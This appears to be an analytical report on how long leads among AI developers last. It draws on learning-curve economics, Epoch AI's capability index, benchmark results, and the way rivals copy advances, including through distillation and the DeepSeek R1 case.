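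These figures are a poor test of whether a leader can pull far ahead of its closest rival, though, because they compare good factories with bad ones. An industry can have many bad factories while its best two are almost equal, and the gap between first and second place matters most for a decisive advantage. Syverson also warns that studies usually measure output by revenue, so a factory that can charge high prices may look more efficient than it is.

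Internet search is a more worrying case because the gap between first and second place lasted. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, up from about 80 per cent in 2009, while Microsoft's Bing handled about 6 per cent. Google's founders had published the idea behind their ranking method in 1998, and Microsoft had plenty of money and engineers. But Google paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default, and each search gave it more data about which results people wanted, which rivals could not buy. In 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of that data with qualified competitors.

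Google has dominated search for more than a decade without gaining power over everyone else, and a court could still rule against it. That supports the economists in one respect, but the length of Google's lead is evidence against their view that leads are short.

### When experience makes the leader cheaper

Economists have studied this kind of self-reinforcing lead most closely in manufacturing, where they call it "learning by doing". A company's costs fall as its total past output grows, because its workers and engineers find out what goes wrong. In memory chips, a standard example, a maker may have to throw away as much as 90 per cent of its output when a chip is new, but less than 10 per cent later. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and finds that costs fell by about 20 per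 cent each time experience doubled.

A small example shows what follows. Let a chip cost $100 to make when its maker has the experience of 1,000 chips, and let this cost fall by 20 per cent with each doubling. The formula is

unit cost = $100 × (experience ÷ 1,000)^−0.32

where the exponent is the one that turns a doubling into a 20 per cent fall. Two companies have each made 1,000 chips. The leader then carries on and the follower stops.

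If all learning stays inside each company, a company gains experience only from its own output. By the time the leader has made 8,000 chips, it has doubled its output three times and its cost per chip is $100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about $51. The follower's is still $100. The leader can charge $90 and make a good profit, while the follower would lose money on every sale at that price. The follower then makes no sales to learn from, and the gap keeps growing.

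Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from one made by a competitor. If a company's experience is therefore its own output plus a third of its rival's, then when the leader has made 8,000 chips, a follower that has made 1,000 has the experience of 1,000 + 2,667 = 3,667. The follower's cost is then about $66, although it has made no more chips.

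| Leader's total output | Leader's cost, no leaks | Follower's cost, no leaks | Leader's cost, with leaks | Follower's cost, with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | $100 | $100 | $91 | $91 |
| 8,000 chips | $51 | $100 | $51 | $66 |
| 64,000 chips | $26 | $100 | $26 | $37 |

Leaks cap the follower's handicap, which would otherwise have no limit. With them, the leader can have at most three times the follower's experience, so the follower's cost can be at most about 42 per cent higher. A gap that large could still ruin a maker of memory chips, which customers buy largely on price.

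A follower could also catch up by selling at a loss. Suppose nothing leaks, and the leader stops at 8,000 chips and sells at its cost of $51 a chip. The follower could match it by making another 7,000 chips and selling them at the same price, losing about $98,000. Investors who expected a good return afterwards might cover that loss, but it would be larger if the leader kept producing.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether competition will last. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, identify conditions under which competition among firms whose costs fall with experience ends in monopoly, and others under which it continues. An earlier version with the same title (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1985) considers an established firm and a rival that can enter at any time for a small fee it cannot recover. In its central example, the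 threat of entry does not change the established firm's behaviour. This challenges the idea that profits attract entrants, because a newcomer with no experience has high costs and will not pay even a small fee to start a price war it expects to lose.

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that learn from their sales and compete for one buyer after another. A market has "increasing dominance" if the leader is more likely than the follower to win the next sale. In a stronger version, the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. Both hold if the firms care very little or a great deal about future profits, but they can fail between these extremes. In some of the paper's examples, firms learn everything they can from two sales and neither form of dominance appears. A firm with nothing left to learn gains less from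 another sale than a rival that is still learning, so the rival may cut its price further.

They also found that when dominance grows with the length of the lead, learning makes the firms worse off, although society gains. This is probably because each firm gives up its expected future profits by charging low prices to win early sales. A market can therefore look intensely competitive, with falling prices and heavy losses, while it is moving toward a single winner, so low prices alone are weak evidence that nobody will dominate.

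In the chip industry, two things kept early leads from becoming permanent. First, the gains from learning shrank as production improved. A maker that goes from 10 to 90 per cent usable chips cuts its cost per good chip to a ninth, if a bad chip costs as much to make as a good one, but perfect production would then save only another 10 per cent. Second, Irwin and Klenow found little sign that experience with one generation of chips lowered costs in the next. The effect was marginal in two generations and insignificant in the other five, so makers largely competed afresh with each new chip.

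They also found that learning crossed borders as easily as it moved between firms in the same country. Newer work finds effects of similar size but gives a less reassuring explanation for them. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a learning rate of about 22 per cent and large spillovers between countries. They think knowledge moves through customers who order chips from manufacturers in several countries, and through foreign investment, joint research and licences. Most of these channels work only if somebody decides to share, and companies can also cut a country off from the newest technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

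### Four conditions for a short lead

In the industries that support the economists' prior, four conditions kept leads short. Where one of them failed, a lead could last.

1. Knowledge leaks to rivals. Mansfield's firms could keep a new product's details to themselves for only about a year. But secrecy became more important to American companies between 1983 and 1994, and leaks between chip makers depended partly on their willingness to share. A developer that stopped publishing and selling access to its best work would leak less than these companies did.

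2. Rivals can buy the inputs. Copying the products in the 1981 study still cost about two-thirds as much as inventing them, and executives thought that only three to five companies could duplicate a major innovation. Microsoft had the money to compete with Google but could not buy its search data. For an AI developer, the scarce inputs include chips, electricity and experienced researchers.

3. Returns to scale run out. A chip maker with 90 per cent usable output has little left to gain from more experience, so a smaller rival can approach its costs. If costs kept falling with size, the market would be a natural monopoly.

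4. Progress does not feed on itself. In the chip example the leader has to double its total output for each further 20 per cent cut in cost, so its improvement slows as it goes on. The opposite would happen if every advance made the next one easier to find. Chips come closest to this among the products in these studies, since engineers use computers to design them, but people still did the research. The history of manufacturing is therefore a poor guide to a company whose product can do the research itself.

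## How long have AI leads lasted since 2023?

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable AI model for about a year after its release in March 2023, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model since has stayed first for much longer than three months. Rivals usually took years to copy the products in Mansfield's studies, so AI knowledge seems to spread much faster, as the economists' argument requires. But the AI figures come from one index and describe models, not companies. Developers outside the leading group have also taken much longer to catch up than the leaders have taken to overtake one another.

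### How the index turns test results into a score

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index depends on a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent on the benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all three values from the same test results. It needs at least four informative results for each model, meaning scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

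Two of its benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in machine learning, has a slope of 0.08. The formula gives these expected scores for models of different ability:

| Model's ECI score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 33% | 43% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 166 | 98.7% | 84% |
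| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

A rise from 142 to 150 on the index adds 39 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 16 on WeirdML. An equal rise from 166 to 174 adds only about one point on ARC-AGI. Two models can therefore look almost equal on a benchmark just because it is too easy for both.

Epoch AI set the scale, which has no natural zero, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and placed all other models relative to those two. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

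Percentage leads on the index can mislead because its zero is arbitrary. Kedrosky, for example, calculated that the best model's lead over the 90th-percentile model fell from 26 per cent to 6 per cent. Suppose he divided one score by the other, and that the first figure dates from when GPT-4 led with a score of 126. The 90th-percentile model would then have scored 100, a gap of 26 points. With a leader near 160, a 6 per cent lead is about nine points. If Epoch AI had subtracted 50 from every score, which would be just as valid, the same two gaps would be 52 per cent and 9 per cent. The lead did shrink, but points measure it better. The 90th percentile also depends on how many small and old models are on the list.

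Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Google DeepMind, one of the competing developers, funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that members of its safety team were among the co-authors. Epoch AI runs the index independently and owns all rights to it.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's o1 held first place for a little over three months, longer than any other model since GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It was an early example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in March 2025.

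The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median leader stayed first for about seven weeks. The article adds that new leaders now arrive sooner but improve less on the models they replace, which makes GPT-4's yearlong lead look like an outlier.

The lead sometimes changed by a very small margin. In Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, Claude 3 Opus had 126.8 points to GPT-4's 126. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so using a few different tests could have made its time in the lead months shorter or longer. The same is true of many later changes in the lead.

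The count also appears to include changes of lead within one company, such as from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to its GPT-5.5 Pro. The lead changes less often when counted by company. Among the main releases in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, an OpenAI model had the top score for all but about five weeks between 7 August 2025 and 28 May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in November and December, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14 days in February and March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have led in February, but OpenAI released a model the same day that scored 0.6 points higher.

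Even this finding depends on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. In its December 2025 figures, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, the model that had supposedly overtaken it. By May 2026 more results had come in, and GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. The gap was small both times and the revision reversed the order, so nobody can say with confidence which company led that winter.

The lead kept changing hands in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed first for nine or ten weeks, somewhat longer than the typical leader. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra at 169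 by then, up from 166.

Epoch AI has changed its statistical method and can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. GPT-6 Astra therefore has hardly any lead, since its closest rival has a better than one-in-four chance of being the stronger model.

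Different indexes can rank different models first. While Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra in first place, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Fable 5.1. Both organisations combine many tests, but they choose and weight them differently. The number of lead changes would also differ between the two indexes.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that American companies built every model that has led its index since 2023, and that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

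That analysis stopped in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. Several have done so since. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow an update, which counts a model as overtaken only when a Chinese model has a higher score:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
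| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

Chinese companies' delay in matching American models became much shorter after GPT-4 and has changed little since. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 two weeks before Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it, and Alibaba also reached that level around then. The three companies seem to learn how to build a model of a given quality at about the same time, but they have not cut the delay to the month or two that the leading American companies take to match one another.

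Open-weight models seem to be closer. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by an average of about three months, or seven points. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or eight points. The increase is too small to be good evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier estimate's uncertainty range was about one month to more than five.

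The figures for Chinese and open-weight models differ, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, partly because the open-weight group has included American models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. The gap has therefore varied widely around its average. Followers come close while everybody uses similar methods, and fall back when a leader finds a new method.

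The other reason is that Epoch AI used a more generous definition of catching up for open-weight models than for Chinese models.

### What eight points are worth in months

Since April 2024 the best models have gained about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace of about eight, according to Epoch AI. A follower eight points behind should therefore need

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

to reach the leader's present level. Yet Epoch AI reports that open-weight models are eight points behind and only four months behind. Both numbers are correct, because they answer slightly different questions.

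On 28 May 2026, the last day of the analysis, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 with 151.6 points. The overall leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4, a gap close to the average of eight. The record first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it from about 150 to 153.5. By this strict measure, the lag is a little over six months, almost the same as in the straight-line calculation.

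In its main estimate, Epoch AI allows for measurement error by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results, recalculating every score, and comparing the open-weight model with each past leader. The open-weight model counts as having caught up with a leader if it outscores that leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Suppose Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points higher, but failed it against the next leaders. The relevant date would then be 5 February 2026, when those models appeared.

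| Method | Date when the leader was last at the follower's level | Lag on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line at 15 points a year | none needed | 6.2 months |
| Strict comparison of scores | 17 November 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Allowing for measurement error | 4 February 2026 | 3.7 months |

An allowance of 2.6 points shortens the lag by more than two months. Epoch AI says that its four-month average would become six months under the strict rule. The shorter figure is the time since the leader became distinguishable from the follower, and the longer one is the time the follower probably needs to match a given level. The longer figure is the better measure of how long a company could hold an advantage.

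The conversion also assumes a steady pace, but progress may have sped up again. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in late April 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in early November, a gain of 15 points in six and a half months. The trend would have produced about eight. This comparison is rough because the scoring method changed, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2 is only one data point, though they also put it above the trend. If the faster pace continued, a follower six months behind would trail by about 14 points.

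### Companies that joined the race or returned to it

The economists' argument depends on new competitors as well as quick copying. The clearest example of a new competitor is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached the front group in a little over two years, when Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the index, level with o3's 147.3.

Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4, and it scored 2.6 points higher. A company with access to billions of dollars could enter the market, but economists find that entry is open to far more companies in most software markets.

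Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched GPT-4's score in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ten months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on the index. Meta nearly matched the leading models in 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B but then fell behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133, and OpenAI's o3, released eleven days later, scored 147. At 15 points a year, that 14-point gap is about 11 months.

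A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, about two months behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. By September 2026 a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and three points behind Fable 5.1. A company as wealthy as Meta could therefore recover from a lag of nearly a year. But while anyone could download the Llama models, developers can use Muse Spark only through Meta's own service, so imitators gained less from it than from Llama.

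### Prices and revenue

The leaders also compete on price. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 for 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a unit of text a little shorter than a word). About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

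Cheaper models also catch up with expensive ones from the same company. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra 11 weeks after that model's release, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Over a longer period, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter for three years, or roughly 13-fold a year (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Among other transformative technologies, the closest they found was DNA sequencing, whose price fell four times more slowly. A company that stopped improving its models would therefore lose most of the value of its best one within a year, even if it kept all its customers at first.

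Sales have shifted much as the capability lead has. In Stewart's chart, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $65 billion by October 2026, and OpenAI's was $40 billion. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

It is unclear from these figures which company is bigger, because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full. If OpenAI did the same, its revenue in September would have been about $70 billion, according to Axios, slightly more than Anthropic's in Stewart's chart. Either way, OpenAI's early lead in capability and users did not give it a lasting hold on the market, since a company that trailed it by a year in 2023 now sells about as much.

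The market looks far less open to anyone else. The six Chinese developers in Stewart's chart together earned $11 billion, about a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earned the most, at $4 billion. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models follow the American leaders most closely, earned about $1 billion each. Developers eight months behind in capability have had sales dozens of times smaller, partly because many of them give their models away.

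### Why close scores can mislead

The strongest reason to doubt the record is that developers can see most of the tests in advance and train models to do well on them, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI says that open-weight developers seem to do this more aggressively, and that the true gap between open and closed models may therefore be wider than the index suggests.

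Private tests give some support to this. Artificial Analysis found a much wider gap between the leader and the best open-weight developer after adding more private questions to its index. It had also added harder tests, which may explain part of the increase, because easy tests hide differences between strong models, as ARC-AGI does in the table above. Under either explanation, the old index understated the gap.

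The leading companies train for measurable skills too. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have deliberately tried to improve. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that the laboratories have not trained for much. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real speed-up. But if all the laboratories aim at the same checkable skills, their scores will stay close together whether or not their models are equally good at anything else.

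The other problem is that the best models typically solve nearly all of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions, lasted months. When the organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In September OpenAI announced that *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 99.9 per cent.

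The November results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, while *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models on the standard setup, so users who build their own software around a model could find either company ahead.

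As models reach perfect scores on more benchmarks, the index becomes less certain at the top. Its formula never predicts exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99 per cent implies a model about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 per cent implies one about 33 points above it. The choice of cut-off can therefore move the estimate for a model with many perfect scores. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) makes this criticism of the new method. Epoch AI reduces the effect by combining many benchmarks, and the newest models still fail many tasks on the harder ones.

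Mowshowitz's review of Fable 5.2 gives another reason practical gaps can be wide. He writes that for most purposes it is not noticeably better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, and that its advantage appears on long, complex or difficult tasks. Averaging over many benchmarks dilutes this advantage. In research, or in breaking into a well-defended computer system, the difficult tasks are the ones that matter, so two models with similar averages could differ a lot in the power they give their owners.

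High scores are also weak evidence that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee. Here the tests overstate the abilities of all the leaders alike, which makes their closeness less impressive but doesn't show that one of them is further ahead than its scores suggest.

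Models' strengths also differ by subject. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, Lee found that it scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues saw the same weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Software engineering matters more than most subjects here because a company that leads in it may be able to speed up its own research.

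Some errors instead make gaps look wider than they are. Epoch AI scores a model only after enough results have come in, and it noted in October 2025 that the newest open-weight models were still missing from the index, so the gap that month was probably narrower than it looked. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released, which would make the true gap wider than the index shows. On balance, the errors seem to understate gaps more often than they overstate them, particularly the gap between the leading companies and everyone else.

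### The top three and the rest

Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the record on Epoch AI's index: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2. Since early 2024, a lead among these three companies has usually lasted weeks, or at most a few months, much as the economists expected. In mid-November 2026 their best models were within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis' index, and Anthropic's second model, Opus 5.5, was only one point behind Google's best. The objections to benchmarks weaken this finding less than the other findings, because all three companies train for the same public tests and there is no obvious reason why one would gain more from this than the others.

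Meta and xAI have each come within three points of the leader on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that four or five companies could take the lead if one of the top three fell behind. The executives Levin surveyed thought about the same number of firms could copy a major innovation. But these AI companies are all American and depend on many of the same suppliers and investors, so a single shock could remove several from competition at once.

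Chinese companies have repeatedly matched the leaders' earlier results on public tests, usually seven to nine months later, and this lag has hardly shortened since 2025. It is strong evidence that no American company can keep a capability it has already developed to itself for long. It is also evidence that imitation alone has not brought a follower level with the leaders. If progress became fast enough for an eight-month lead to be decisive, the Chinese developers' record of catching up would not protect them.

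## How do rivals copy an advance in AI?

Rivals can close much of the gap without stealing anything. A developer reveals part of what they need when it announces a model, and they learn more through papers, former employees, customers and shared suppliers.

### How knowledge gets out

When a company announces an advance, its rivals learn that the advance is possible. Laboratories have more ideas than they can afford to test, and they can use a competitor's success to decide which ones to fund. A company that sells a product based on an advance cannot hide that it works.

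Rivals learn methods from published research. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Rivals can also learn what a laboratory is working on from its publications and hiring. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a research paper and the hiring of the researcher Noam Brown both suggested that OpenAI was working on reasoning before it released a reasoning model. By the middle of 2024, they write, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer.

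Employees who leave for a rival or start one bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers from Meta and Google founded the French developer Mistral, which released a strong open-weight model within a year. People can be punished for taking files, but the law can do little about what they remember. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

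Anyone who buys access to a model can study its answers to learn what it does well and infer how its developer trained it. Rivals can also use distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can use one expensive query many times (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

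Rivals can also modify and retrain models with open weights, which lets ideas spread from China to the United States as well. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

Rivals can also buy training material from outside suppliers, which is a less familiar channel. To train a model on practical work, a developer needs environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) explains that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. The leaders in effect pay much of the cost of developing their competitors' training material.

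### From o1 to R1

Rivals used several of these channels to copy reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later.

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach o1 to work through a long "chain of thought" before answering. Its charts showed that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, showing them a summary instead, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

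DeepSeek published its own recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learnt only to predict text. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them, giving 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. (A smaller rule, which rewarded the right layout, does not affect the example below.) The training method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

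advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A good starting model therefore matters a lot, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty to getting one.

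Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The researchers had given it no examples of human reasoning to imitate. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's finished version of o1.

The costs that made R1 famous cover different stages of the work. Guo and colleagues priced the time on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour, and Epoch AI used the same price for the base model:

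| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model, V3 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Adding reasoning therefore cost $294,000, about a twentieth as much as training the base model. Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was understating its costs, but none of these figures includes salaries, failed experiments or the price of owning the chips. The table also leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model.

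How quickly DeepSeek caught up depends on the measure used. Epoch AI judged R1 roughly equal to o1, which scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for both. Epoch expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite score, R1 was 12 points behind, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until it updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first o1 release.

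### Did DeepSeek copy o1's answers?

Several people alleged that DeepSeek had reached this level by distilling OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. After R1 appeared, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning. Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this was unintentional. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company also told the journal Nature's referees that R1 had not learnt from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI. Neither statement covers the examples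 of ordinary conversation and writing that R1 inherited from V3.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the R1 paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had trained R1 without OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried the recipe, and their results suggested that it was good enough to work without them. These results are the best evidence available because they do not depend on trusting DeepSeek, though they do not show whether DeepSeek itself copied o1's reasoning.

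In September 2026 three US agencies made a broader accusation, alleging that a distillation campaign begun in late 2024 had contributed to the training of V3 and R1. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. These four came out after January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the original R1, though they may have helped with later versions. Only some variants of GPT-4 on the list are old enough to have been used for the original R1, and the list does not include o1.

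### The dispute of 2026

In an advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad. They alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from these models in millions of exchanges. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

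Billions of tokens are enough to teach a model a skill, though they are a tiny fraction of the text used in its initial training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the examples it used to teach R1 to reason and converse came to about 4.3 billion, or 0.03 per cent as many. Buying that much text from o1 at $60 per million output tokens would have cost about $260,000. Distillation on the alleged scale could therefore transfer a valuable ability cheaply, but only to a company that had already built a strong base model.

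The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or other reporters. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

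The Chinese defence is partly right, because developers everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal. The complaint is about mass use of rivals' models in breach of their terms of service, often through false accounts. CyberScoop adds that the American companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

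It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

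Lambert thinks that a focus on distillation overlooks environments, because current training relies so heavily on practice with automatic checks. In his view, Chinese laboratories can keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that resembles the test. The R1 result supports him, since training on checked answers raised the model's score fivefold without a teacher model. American companies have also matched one another, and nobody in this dispute accuses them of relying on mass distillation to do it, which shows that developers can catch up by other means.

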